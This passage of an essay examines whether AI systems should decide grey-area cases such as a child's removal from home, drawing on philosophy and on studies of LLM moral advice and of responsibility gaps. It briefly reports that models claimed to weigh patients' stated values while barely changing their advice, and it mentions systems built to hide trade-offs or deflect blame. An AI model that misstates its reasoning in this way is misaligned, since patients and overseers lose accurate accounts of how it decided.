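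Some of those physicians may have disagreed about what would happen to the patient rather than what mattered. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) helps separate these two kinds of disagreement. Three people read 100 everyday dilemmas, along with the consequences of each action. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable.

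Vague standards cause disagreement even among people who agree on the facts and share the same values. Suppose two judges accept that Danny has a 10 percent chance of serious injury in the next month, and care equally about keeping families together. They can still disagree about whether that risk is "imminent danger". Minnesota's adult protection workers similarly disagreed about whether a caregiver was meeting an adult's needs.

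A legislature could replace the vague phrase with a rule, such as never leaving a child under six alone for more than ten minutes. That would be easier to apply, but it would cover a mother who took longer than that to get help from a neighbor, and not a father who was at home but unconscious. A model trained on past rulings could predict how judges would apply the vague phrase. Where judges are split, though, even an accurate model could only predict that they would disagree.

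### Is a score evidence about this family?

Many people are also reluctant to act against a family because of what happened in similar families, even if the forecast is accurate. Philosophers of law have studied this reluctance through simpler cases. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that a weaving cab forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car, and she sues Red Cab. She didn't see the cab's color, but Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs in town that night. A civil court only has to find that her claim is more likely true than not, and 60 percent seems to meet that standard, yet most people are uncomfortable making Red Cab pay.

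A higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man while Simonson, acting independently, fires five. One pellet kills the man, and nobody can tell whose it was. There is a 95 percent chance it came from Tice's gun, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two kinds of evidence that are equally likely to be right. In one version, a witness who is about 70 percent reliable says that a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts will rely on the witness but typically not on the company's share of the buses.

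Thomson suspects that the difference is causal. If a witness saw a red cab, its color would explain what he saw. Evidence that Red Cab had just thrown its drivers a drunken party would also count, because the party would help explain why one of them was weaving. The company's share of the town's cabs has neither kind of causal connection to the accident.

Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would have decided differently. But the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses, so a court relying on that figure would still have found against the company.

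Suppose Danny's score is 19. If Tess had restarted treatment last week and filled the kitchen with food, the county's records might not show it yet, in which case the score would still be 19. A report from his teacher that he arrived hungry would be more sensitive, because she probably wouldn't have called if he had eaten. The score does better on Thomson's test. Tess's addiction could cause neglect, much as the party could cause bad driving, so a record of it is evidence about her in particular. But an old jail stay may only be something she shares with parents who lost their children.

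The usual reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that about 30 of every 100 buses the witness identifies as Blue Bus buses will belong to someone else. A caseworker who feels sure about Tess is also relying on homes she has seen before, and her judgment has an error rate even if nobody has measured it.

Enoch and colleagues think courts shouldn't give up accuracy for better-grounded beliefs. They ask whether you would choose for your children a criminal justice system in which courts convict only when they know the defendant is guilty, or one in which they convict fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

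Their own defense of the courts' caution is based on incentives. Suppose 1,000 people attend an event and only ten bought tickets. If a court will convict anyone in the crowd on that statistic, John has no reason to buy a ticket, because it would convict him either way. Similarly, if Tess's record alone decided whether she kept Danny, she would lose one reason to go back to treatment this week.

This argument has little force in Joan's case, because nobody is accusing her of anything and she can't change her prognosis by behaving better. Enoch and colleagues also accept that there may be nothing suspect about using statistics to allocate resources or take precautions. Choosing which family to visit is close to that. Removing Danny is a precaution for him but a grave loss for Tess, so a court should want evidence about how she is caring for him now. Insisting on that evidence could leave some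 children in danger if the score were more accurate than the visit.

The objection is also weaker against a language model that reads the teacher's account and the caseworker's notes. If the notes recorded that Tess was back in treatment, the model's recommendation could change.

### Following a correct answer without understanding it

If an AI system were as reliable on moral questions as a thermometer is on temperature, a judge could follow its correct recommendation to keep Danny at home without knowing why it was right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills argued that adults have strong reasons not to defer like this, even to an expert. She thinks people should aim for moral understanding, which includes being able to give and follow explanations of what is right and to draw moral conclusions. The judge would have the right answer, but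 she couldn't explain it to Tess or work out whether it would still hold if a violent boyfriend moved in.

Hills and another philosopher, McGrath, also argue that an action can't be morally worthy if it rests on deference to someone else's moral judgment, according to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. That may matter to the judge, but whether she deserves credit doesn't affect Danny's safety. One reply, in the blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), is that relying on someone else's moral judgment can be less than ideal without being bad. If the judge ignored a reliable system so that she could develop her own understanding, Danny would be the one harmed by her mistakes.

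Her understanding could still protect him, because someone has to notice when the boyfriend moves in and realize that the old answer no longer applies. The thermometer comparison also holds only if somebody has tested the system. We can test a thermometer against other thermometers, but in a grey-area case we have no agreed answer to compare with the output, so following the reasons is one of the few checks available.

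A language model can give reasons for its recommendation. A judge who tests those reasons against the file and could defend them herself is no longer simply deferring to the model, though a persuasive argument might also mislead her. If understanding consists of the abilities Hills describes, a language model might have it too. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. On Sliwa's view, someone who spent part of her childhood in foster care might understand something about Danny's case that a model could not learn from text.

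### Do language models give good moral advice?

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with replies by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The 900 participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, according to *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, a Scientific American article about an early version of the paper.

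Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison in 2023 with GPT-4, an older model. They used only columns published after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned Appiah's answers in training. They note that some columns in the GPT-4o study may have overlapped with that model's training data. Raters as a whole found Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful. The raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, who picked GPT-4's advice 55.5 percent of the time when they had to choose, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

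The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it is wrong to assume that online raters making quick judgments are more reliable than Appiah. Style may also have influenced the ratings, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier study in which people compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Even so, a high rating shows only that readers found the advice useful or convincing.

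Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used a more demanding standard. For an earlier benchmark, philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 to 72 percent against those lists when they wrote ordinary answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked them to write such lists themselves, the models captured 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points and raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

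GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 date from the first half of 2026, so this is fairly recent evidence that models can identify what matters in a hard case, but it is weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, captured 86 percent of the philosophers' points, about as many as the best models, even though its ordinary answers scored only 54 percent. Listing considerations is evidently much easier than using them well. A model could list Danny's hunger, Tess's love and the harm of separation, and still give one of them far too much weight.

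### Can they tell when a question is open?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models chose which of two patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people picked the less popular patient 17 percent of the time. The models answered each question 60 times and departed from their usual answers 0.2 to 6 percent of the time.

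When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference to most models. In another set of cases, the models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often disagreed with the majority when people were divided.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on about 4,000 human decisions, which made the models better at predicting people's choices and more likely to flip a coin. But most of the coin flips came on cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided.

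Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing 60 answers from one model with answers from 60 people, even though a single person might also give the same answer every time. They argue that the comparison fits how organizations would use a model, because one system would answer for everyone.

The same thing happened with newer models and more realistic cases. Chandak and colleagues gave their 50 cases to 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. In about 82 percent of the cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The models were no less consistent on the cases that most divided the physicians. They usually discussed the values on both sides before choosing, and when the researchers let them decline, they still recommended an option about 99 percent of the time.

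Supporters of delegation claim consistency as one of the main advantages of machines, and it would be odd to want a hospital's software to change its answer about Joan from one day to the next. But a consistent answer can hide disagreement among doctors. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, whereas every patient at a hospital with one model gets that model's priorities.

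Those priorities differ between models. Chandak and colleagues estimated them from the pattern of choices. Eight of the models fell within the range for individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy 6 to 13 percent of the total weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 44 percent. The exact weights are uncertain, because they depend on how reviewers labeled the values in each case, and the physicians were volunteers recruited mainly through academic hospitals.

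Part of the problem may be that models don't detect when they have too little information to answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that filled gaps in incomplete preferences with hidden assumptions, such as putting the missing items in alphabetical order. Adding an "uncertain" option fixed this in some settings but not others.

### Do they follow the patient's values?

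A doctor who used a model to think about Joan's care might tell it that she cares more about comfort than about living longer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much such a statement changes the advice. It used one cancer case and one heart case, each with either no stated preference or one of 12, including "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, recommended treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

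Every response included a claim to have taken the patient's values into account, but the models' ratings moved by only about half a point to one point on average, or 13 to 27 percent of the largest shift the scale allows. When Basu could predict which way a preference should push the advice, Gemini 3 Pro's advice moved that way 62.5 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did every time.

These shifts look smaller than they are because Basu measured each one against a maximum of four points, though a model that starts at 3 can move only two in either direction. He also didn't test how far doctors would move, and sometimes a preference shouldn't change the treatment at all. The differences between models are more worrying. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2's average rating was 3.5, while Gemini 3 Pro's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's were 2. The hospital's choice of model could therefore affect the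 advice more than what the patient says she wants. But Basu used only two cases and had the models rate their own advice, so larger studies are needed to settle this.

The advice may also depend on who seems to be deciding. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 208 dilemmas about rare diseases to 11 models, the newest being GPT-5 from 2025. All 11 favored justice over the other principles, usually as equal shares rather than priority for the sickest. OpenAI's GPT models were much more likely to favor autonomy when the case named an individual as the decision-maker than when it named a committee. Because the cases themselves were different, the decision-maker may not explain the whole difference. A hospital could test this by changing only the named decision-maker in Joan's case.

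All these tests of indecision and patient values used models from 2025 or earlier, so the failures they found may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Chandak and colleagues published their cases and code, which a hospital could use to test a newer system before relying on it.

### Whose values settle what the evidence leaves open?

The claim that AI cannot judge grey areas is partly about ability, and that part may not stay true for long. Models can already identify most of what philosophers think matters in a hard case. The models in these studies were worse at recognizing open questions and adjusting to a patient's values. But training and different instructions improved some of this, and the results don't suggest a permanent limit.

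A more capable model still wouldn't settle whose values should decide a case. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it would predict its own trainer's answer. A modern language model learns from far more people, but someone still has to decide what it should do when those people disagree.

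Suppose 100 experienced caseworkers study Danny's file, and 55 would ask a court to remove him while 45 would leave him at home. A perfect model of their judgment would predict that split, but the county would still have to decide how to use the prediction. It could program the model to follow the majority, and then the views of the 45 would never affect a family like his. It could have the model recommend removal at random 55 percent of the time. That would match the current system, where the outcome depends on which caseworker is on duty, but few parents would accept an official lottery. Or it could have the model report the split and leave the choice to a person.

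Joan's values should guide her care as far as anyone can establish them, and Walter's should decide what happens to his money if he has capacity. But Danny is too young to decide for himself, and Tess's wishes can't settle whether he is safe with her. The decision therefore falls to the law, which leaves much of it to the judge.

A person doesn't necessarily have to decide every grey-area case, because a legislature could choose the trade-off and have a system apply it to everyone. The legislature would have to state how many children it was willing to take from safe homes to prevent one serious injury, and voters could object to the number. A phrase like "imminent danger" gives no number, so each judge has to decide how much risk is too much.

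## Who answers for a wrong decision made by a machine?

Even if a legislature set the acceptable risk, a system that applied it would sometimes be wrong. If a human screener closes a report and the child dies, an inquiry can ask her why she closed it and decide whether she was careless. If a system closes the report instead, there may be a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but no person fairly deserves it.

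### How a harm could leave nobody to blame

The argument that such gaps exist comes mainly from Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow. Put together, it runs:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a learning system will do.
3. So the people who build, buy and run the system may not deserve blame for a particular harm it causes.
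4. The system can't deserve blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame for some of these harms.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, bases the second step on how programming has changed. A programmer who writes every instruction can find the faulty line and deserves the blame for it. The designers of a neural network train it on examples. They have no list of what it has learned and can only infer this from its answers to tests. If the network keeps learning in use, some errors are unavoidable.

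One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely, which meant accepting more false alarms. A false cancer diagnosis harms a healthy patient, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame a programmer for choosing the less dangerous kind of error if everyone knew the program's limits. An expert can't check every result, because the program is meant for places that don't have one.

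Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. Sparrow argues that once the aircraft makes its own choices, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but her orders didn't determine what it did. It is also hard to see what punishing an aircraft would mean.

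Matthias thinks society can't do without learning systems, so it must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. He thinks respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for killing him, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A child's relatives seem to have at least as strong a claim against a county that was supposed to protect him.

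The second step is weaker for a simple risk score, because its designers can list the weights and those weights stay the same until someone updates the model. The step applies better to a language model, which is a neural network.

### If the system closes Danny's report

Suppose Danny's county lets a system close reports without human review. The system closes the fifth report about Danny, and six weeks later a man who has just moved in with Tess kills him. The man deserves blame, and a court can convict him. It is less clear who should answer for the county's failure to visit.

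In one version, several people were careless. The developer knew from its own tests that the system often missed danger from adults new to a household, and didn't tell the county. The official who bought the system never asked for an independent test. The agency's managers ignored two earlier near misses. The hotline worker heard the preschool mention a frightening new boyfriend and left him out of the report. All of them deserve some blame, so there is no gap in responsibility, even though a machine made the decision.

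In the other version, nobody deserves blame for the missed visit, because everyone was careful. The developer disclosed the weakness. The official paid for an independent trial, which found that the system missed 3 of every 100 children in serious danger, while the county's screeners missed 5. The agency visited a random sample of the families whose reports the system closed. The worker entered everything the preschool told her, and the preschool didn't know about the man.

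But the official did know that the system would miss some children. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it can't rule out a particular error. That is a good reason not to blame her for Danny's death, but she still has to explain why she accepted that error rate. She may have to defend it to Tess, and she can't assume that a screener would have missed Danny too, because the three children the system misses need not be among the five that screeners would have missed.

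Blame is only one kind of responsibility, and the others don't all fail with it.

| Kind | The question | When everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Who did wrong, knowingly or carelessly? | Nobody, apart from the man who killed Danny |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court punish or order to pay? | Depends on the law, and may be nobody |
| Duty to explain | Who must give the family reasons? | The agency, if it can find out what the reasons were |
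| Duty to repair | Who must compensate the family and fix the fault? | The agency or developer, if the law or a contract says so |

Even with more careful staff, an agency may be unable to meet its duty to explain. The agency's director can meet Danny's grandmother and defend buying the system, but if the director can't find out why the system closed this report, she can't explain the decision that mattered most to the family. If a human screener had closed it, the grandmother could at least have questioned the screener.

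The county may find a machine's mistakes easier to repair than a tired screener's, because it can't search for everyone the screener misjudged. Once it knows that the system overlooks new adults in a household, it can search for every report the system closed on similar facts and visit those families.

Legal liability is often weak already. In 1984, when Joshua DeShaney was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. A caseworker in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had visited repeatedly and recorded suspicious injuries. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the county hadn't violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because the Constitution generally doesn't require the state to protect people from private violence. State law allows some lawsuits but often limits them. So Danny's relatives might have little chance of winning a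 lawsuit, whether a person or a system closed the report.

### Punishment is harder to replace than compensation

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that most earlier writers on the gap concentrated on who would compensate victims. He points out that someone who did nothing wrong can still pay compensation, but that it is unfair to punish anyone who doesn't deserve it. He cites evidence that all human societies punish, that people will punish even when it leaves them worse off, and that they try to fit the punishment to the offender's guilt. If a machine causes a death and nobody is guilty, people will want to punish someone but have no proper target, a problem Danaher calls the retribution gap.

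A believer in retribution could answer that no punishment is missing, since nobody who deserves it has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that angry people may find a scapegoat, such as the worker nearest the decision, or lose trust in the law. Companies could also exploit our tendency to treat machines as people by designing machines that attract the blame the companies deserve. Similarly, if the county had a chatbot apologize to Danny's grandmother in a gentle voice, she might blame the chatbot instead of the county.

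Child protection differs from Sparrow's case because there is usually a killer to punish, but punishing the killer doesn't always satisfy people. Gabriel Fernandez was eight when his mother and her boyfriend killed him in Los Angeles County in 2013. She went to prison for life and he was sentenced to death. No machine had made the decisions in the case, and prosecutors also charged four social workers with child abuse and falsifying records. In 2020 an appeals court ordered those charges dismissed.

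### Can someone close the gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that harm caused by machines leaves no gap in responsibility. If we can trace the harm to people who deserve blame, we should blame them. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target either, we were wrong to demand blame. He also thinks we can respond by taking measures against designers or users, or by correcting the system.

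*Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 paper on developers' responsibility, questions both responses. It is hard to match designers' penalties to the harm their network caused, and correcting a faulty system doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe ones. Tigard still seems right that an accident doesn't become a crime because people are angry about it. But Danny's family could stop wanting anyone punished and still want to know why nobody came.

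Vallor and Vierkant reply in *Find the Gap* that people routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control, and we hold each other responsible anyway. A caseworker, for example, can't know who will move into a home next month. They think holding people responsible is justified partly because it helps them become more responsible. If so, we can keep holding the officials who run a system responsible, even if doing the same to the system would not make it more responsible.

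Control doesn't require detailed prediction. An official who can switch the system off, or bar it from closing reports about children under six, has a good deal of control over whether it harms those children. She can't foresee which child it will miss, just as a hospital director who decides how many nurses work at night can't foresee which patient they will miss.

Another option is to decide in advance who will take responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends that people in healthcare take it on together when they can't resolve their uncertainty about a system. Danaher considers a version modeled on military command, in which a company's senior managers would answer for whatever its robots did. Knowing this before going into business might make them more careful.

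Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The United States executed Yamashita, a Japanese general, in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. The case shows the limit of taking responsibility in advance. A director can promise to explain the system's errors, pay for them and resign if there are too many, but her promise can't make her guilty of errors she couldn't have prevented.

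Compensation doesn't require guilt. Under strict liability, a person or company has to pay for certain harms even if they were careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so a victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Proving a defect could still be difficult in Danny's case, because a system that misses fewer children than people do may not count as defective.

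A public fund would compensate families without a dispute over whether the system was defective. The United States already has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. A county could pay into a similar fund for every report its system closes. The cost would give the county some reason to choose a better system, but a family that received only a payment still wouldn't know what went wrong.

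Agencies also spread responsibility thinly without software. Several screeners, a caseworker and their supervisors may each have handled one of Danny's earlier reports, and each could say that her decision was reasonable given the information she had. If nobody deserves much blame for the result, there is already something like a responsibility gap. Delegation could narrow the gap if the county named one official to answer for the system, but it would widen the gap if the county could blame the developer and the developer could blame the county's data.

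### Could the gap be a good thing?

*AI can recommend; humans must decide*, a letter in The Star, discusses an imagined patient on life support. In it, Ng Kwan Hoong, an emeritus professor of biomedical imaging, objects that AI "does not bear the weight of the decisions it informs". Six years after describing the retribution gap, Danaher argued that this can be an advantage.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) is about choices in which meeting one moral obligation means sacrificing another. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs, because the obligation you didn't meet remains. If you choose a vacation in Aruba over a summer in New York,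 you may go on wishing you had seen New York. But if you think you were married on a Friday and learn that it was a Saturday, you stop believing it was a Friday.

People can deny that anything was lost, accept the burden themselves, or pass the choice to someone else. Passing it to a person moves the distress to that person. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. A machine doesn't suffer, so delegating to it could remove the burden. But this works only if we accept that no one is responsible for the choice any longer, because finding a person to blame each time would bring the burden back.

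He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of the competing values. He also warns that people who delegate too often may get worse at making moral decisions.

Danaher's idea has a precedent in *Tragic Choices* (1978), in which the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies ration things that people may die without. They distinguished the decision about how much to provide from the decision about who gets it. Seattle had too few dialysis machines in the 1960s, so a committee of mostly laypeople chose which patients to treat. The public was outraged to learn that the committee considered patients' jobs and churchgoing. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to almost everyone who needed dialysis.

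Calabresi and Bobbitt called juries "aresponsible" because a jury reaches a verdict without giving reasons and then disbands. That lets a community settle a terrible question without admitting which value it has sacrificed. They doubted any such method would satisfy people for long, because its drawbacks eventually become obvious. Like a jury, an AI system that closed reports without giving reasons would hide its priorities, but it would apply the same ones to every family for years.

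The distinction between how much to provide and who gets it exposes a weakness in Danaher's argument. A county that can investigate only one of two families may face a tragic choice, but it could have hired more caseworkers earlier. If the county hands the choice to a system and calls the choice tragic, attention shifts away from the people who set the budget. Danaher discusses a related objection, "agency laundering", in which people hide their part in a harm by delegating the decision. He answers that an organization should have to show openly that a choice really is tragic before delegating it. That would help only if whoever judges this claim can also question the budget.

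Another objection is that a lottery could spare people the burden just as well. Danaher agrees that a lottery suits some cases where people's claims are equal, such as choosing who must leave a sinking raft. When the claims aren't equal, he thinks people will want a method that weighs them. People wouldn't want the county to decide Danny's case by lottery if checking the kitchen would show that he was safe.

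The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation reduces responsibility at all. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, he sees no reason why they wouldn't be responsible when a machine divides it. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the result is bad. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may do best to let an arbitrator decide, and they aren't then responsible for where the line goes. The comparison doesn't excuse the county, because both farmers accepted the arbitrator, while Tess never agreed to let software decide whether anyone would check on her son.

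Automation could also make the burden heavier, because someone has to state the trade-offs that people now make without admitting it. Danaher concedes this, but says designers can build systems that don't reveal their trade-offs, and that this is sometimes better. It would be a bad choice for a public agency, because staff would feel less guilty as a result of neither they nor the family being able to see what the decision had sacrificed.

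His argument is more persuasive in Carol and Denise's case. A preference predictor could ease their sense that everything depends on them, perhaps more so if both agreed beforehand to follow it. But if the prediction were wrong, Joan would be the one harmed.

### Does having to answer make people decide better?

Removing the person who answers for a decision would also remove a safeguard if having to answer makes people more careful. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability has this effect only under particular conditions. People think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to someone who is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares about accuracy. It also helps if they don't know that person's views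 and will have to defend how they decided rather than the outcome.

Under other conditions, accountability can make judgment worse. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgments toward it, and people who have already committed to a decision look for ways to defend it. Even careful thinking doesn't always help, because people who expect to justify a judgment may give weight to irrelevant details.

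An inquiry into a child's death usually fails to meet several of these conditions. It starts after the decision, when everyone knows the outcome and the public's view is obvious. Caseworkers also know that a death at home may end their careers, while an unnecessary removal will probably never make the news. A caseworker who wants to protect herself therefore has a reason to ask for removal even when she thinks the child would be better off at home.

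Peter Connelly, known at first as Baby P, died in London in 2007 at 17 months old, after social workers, doctors and police had seen him many times. The case became national news in November 2008. Cafcass, the agency that represents children in English family courts, recorded 6,488 council applications to take children into care in the year to March 2009 and 8,832 the following year, a rise of 36 percent. Applications kept rising for several years, so the publicity probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The extra applications weren't necessarily mistakes, since councils may have been leaving too many children in danger before.

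The government had Sharon Shoesmith, the head of the local children's services, removed from her post. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled the removal unlawful because she hadn't had a fair chance to answer the criticisms. Ministers had shown that someone would be punished for the death without first finding out how far she was responsible for it.

This is one of the better arguments for delegation, since a system has no career to protect and won't treat the next family more harshly because of a headline. But the official who sets its cutoff could still lower it after a death to protect their own career. Every family scoring between the new cutoff and the old one would then get a visit, whereas screeners frightened by a colleague's mistake may change their decisions by different amounts.

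A county could use Lerner and Tetlock's conditions to hold both its caseworkers and that official to account. Outside reviewers could examine a random sample of decisions each year without first learning what happened to the children. They would ask caseworkers how they weighed the evidence and the official why she chose that cutoff. The sample should include removals as well as closed reports, because otherwise the safest way to pass the review would be to remove more children.

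## Do people have a claim to be judged by a person?

Suppose a county uses an AI system that decides child removals more accurately than its judges do. A named official answers for the results, and a fund pays families when the system is wrong. The system orders Tess's son, Danny, into foster care. Tess might accept all of the county's arrangements and still object that no person decided to take him. If she has a claim to a human decision, accuracy and compensation cannot satisfy it.

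Her objection could mean several things. She might want someone who can hear her reply, or someone who will have to live with the decision. She might think that only people voters can question should have this kind of power over her. Or she might worry about what happens to a community that no longer makes such decisions itself.

### Someone who can hear a reply

Plato's *Laws* compares two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribing without explaining or listening, then rushes to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, and he asks the patient and the patient's friends about the illness, explains what he has learned, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) opens a discussion of AI judges with this passage. Most of us would want the second doctor even if both cured equally many people.

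The philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory of the "second-person standpoint" helps explain what the first doctor leaves out. Two people take up this standpoint when they make and recognize demands on each other. A review of Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The private has a reason to obey because the sergeant has the authority to give the order and hold him accountable for disobeying, not because the sergeant enjoys watching soldiers exercise. But the sergeant can't hold the private accountable unless the private is able to see the order as justified. Darwall thinks this commits the sergeant to treating the private as fundamentally an equal, who can make demands too.

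A court that orders Tess to hand over Danny is making a demand of her. If Darwall is right, the court owes her reasons that she could recognize as good even though they go against her, and she must be able to dispute them. She might offer new information, such as that she restarted treatment on Tuesday. She might also accuse the court of unfairly treating an illness as indifference to her son, and the judge would have to consider whether that is true.

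A language model could do much of this. It could read Tess's statement, change its recommendation and write out its reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each ruling. But if a claimant asked for an explanation, the referee might defend reasons that the AI had written and the referee had only read.

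Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the model's own reasons wouldn't be enough either, because an AI system can't take responsibility for applying a judgment to a particular person's life. Perhaps the county could take responsibility instead. The review of Darwall's book suggests that people who act together can make and answer demands as a group, unlike people who happen to be caught in the same snowstorm. A county acts together, so it could owe Tess an answer for what its system did, though it would still need to send someone to give that answer.

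One objection is that human officials often don't listen, like the bad doctor Plato described. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that an official may rank people quickly, dislike them or expose their failings in public, and that a machine's impersonal decision might be less humiliating. A defendant can find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Officials also make many decisions without giving reasons, such as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

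This reply shows that a human decision-maker isn't enough. Suppose a judge has already made up her mind and gives Tess four minutes. A system that changed its answer when Tess's clinic confirmed her treatment would serve her better. Tess can reasonably demand a hearing before anyone takes Danny, with someone who can change the result. A responsive system could provide part of that, but it couldn't owe her an answer. An official who owed her one would need the power to overturn the system's decision, and then a person would be deciding Tess's case.

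Tess might also ask for mercy, such as another month to find a place in treatment. Tasioulas cites a British Supreme Court judge, Lord Sales, who described a common fear that AI judges would not respond to such pleas. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That is true, but she could still have a claim to ask someone who has the power to grant it.

### Someone who has to live with it

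In 1976 Bernard Williams, whose view of moral conflict Danaher borrowed, described a truck driver who runs over a child. As Sussman (2014) retells the case in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts in front of him. He has done nothing wrong, yet we would expect him to feel something close to self-reproach, which Williams called agent-regret. Bystanders can also wish the accident hadn't happened, but they can't feel agent-regret about it because they weren't the ones who ran over the child.

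A judge who carefully decides to leave Danny at home may feel the same way if Tess's next boyfriend hurts him. If she shrugged and said that her error rate was excellent, we would think she had failed to understand what she had done. Susienka thinks that even when a decision is correct, people deserve a decision-maker who can "bear the moral weight". She bases this on recognition respect, which is the respect we owe people simply because they are people. A judge and a mother are both vulnerable to loss, and this helps the judge grasp what she is taking away. Christian Kerr, a social work lecturer, makes a related argument about his own profession in *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work* (2023). He writes that social workers' fallibility underlies their capacity for empathy and is also why they must be accountable.

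But the judge's regret doesn't help Danny. After a thousand hearings she may not feel much, and if she does, it may make her too quick to remove the next child. The prospect of regret could make her more careful, but her accuracy would already reflect that, and we are assuming the system is more accurate still.

If two judges were equally accurate but only one lost sleep over her cases, most parents would probably choose that one. Few would do so if it meant that one more child in the county died each year. Regret therefore seems a good reason to prefer a person when little else is at stake, but not a good enough reason to accept much more harm.

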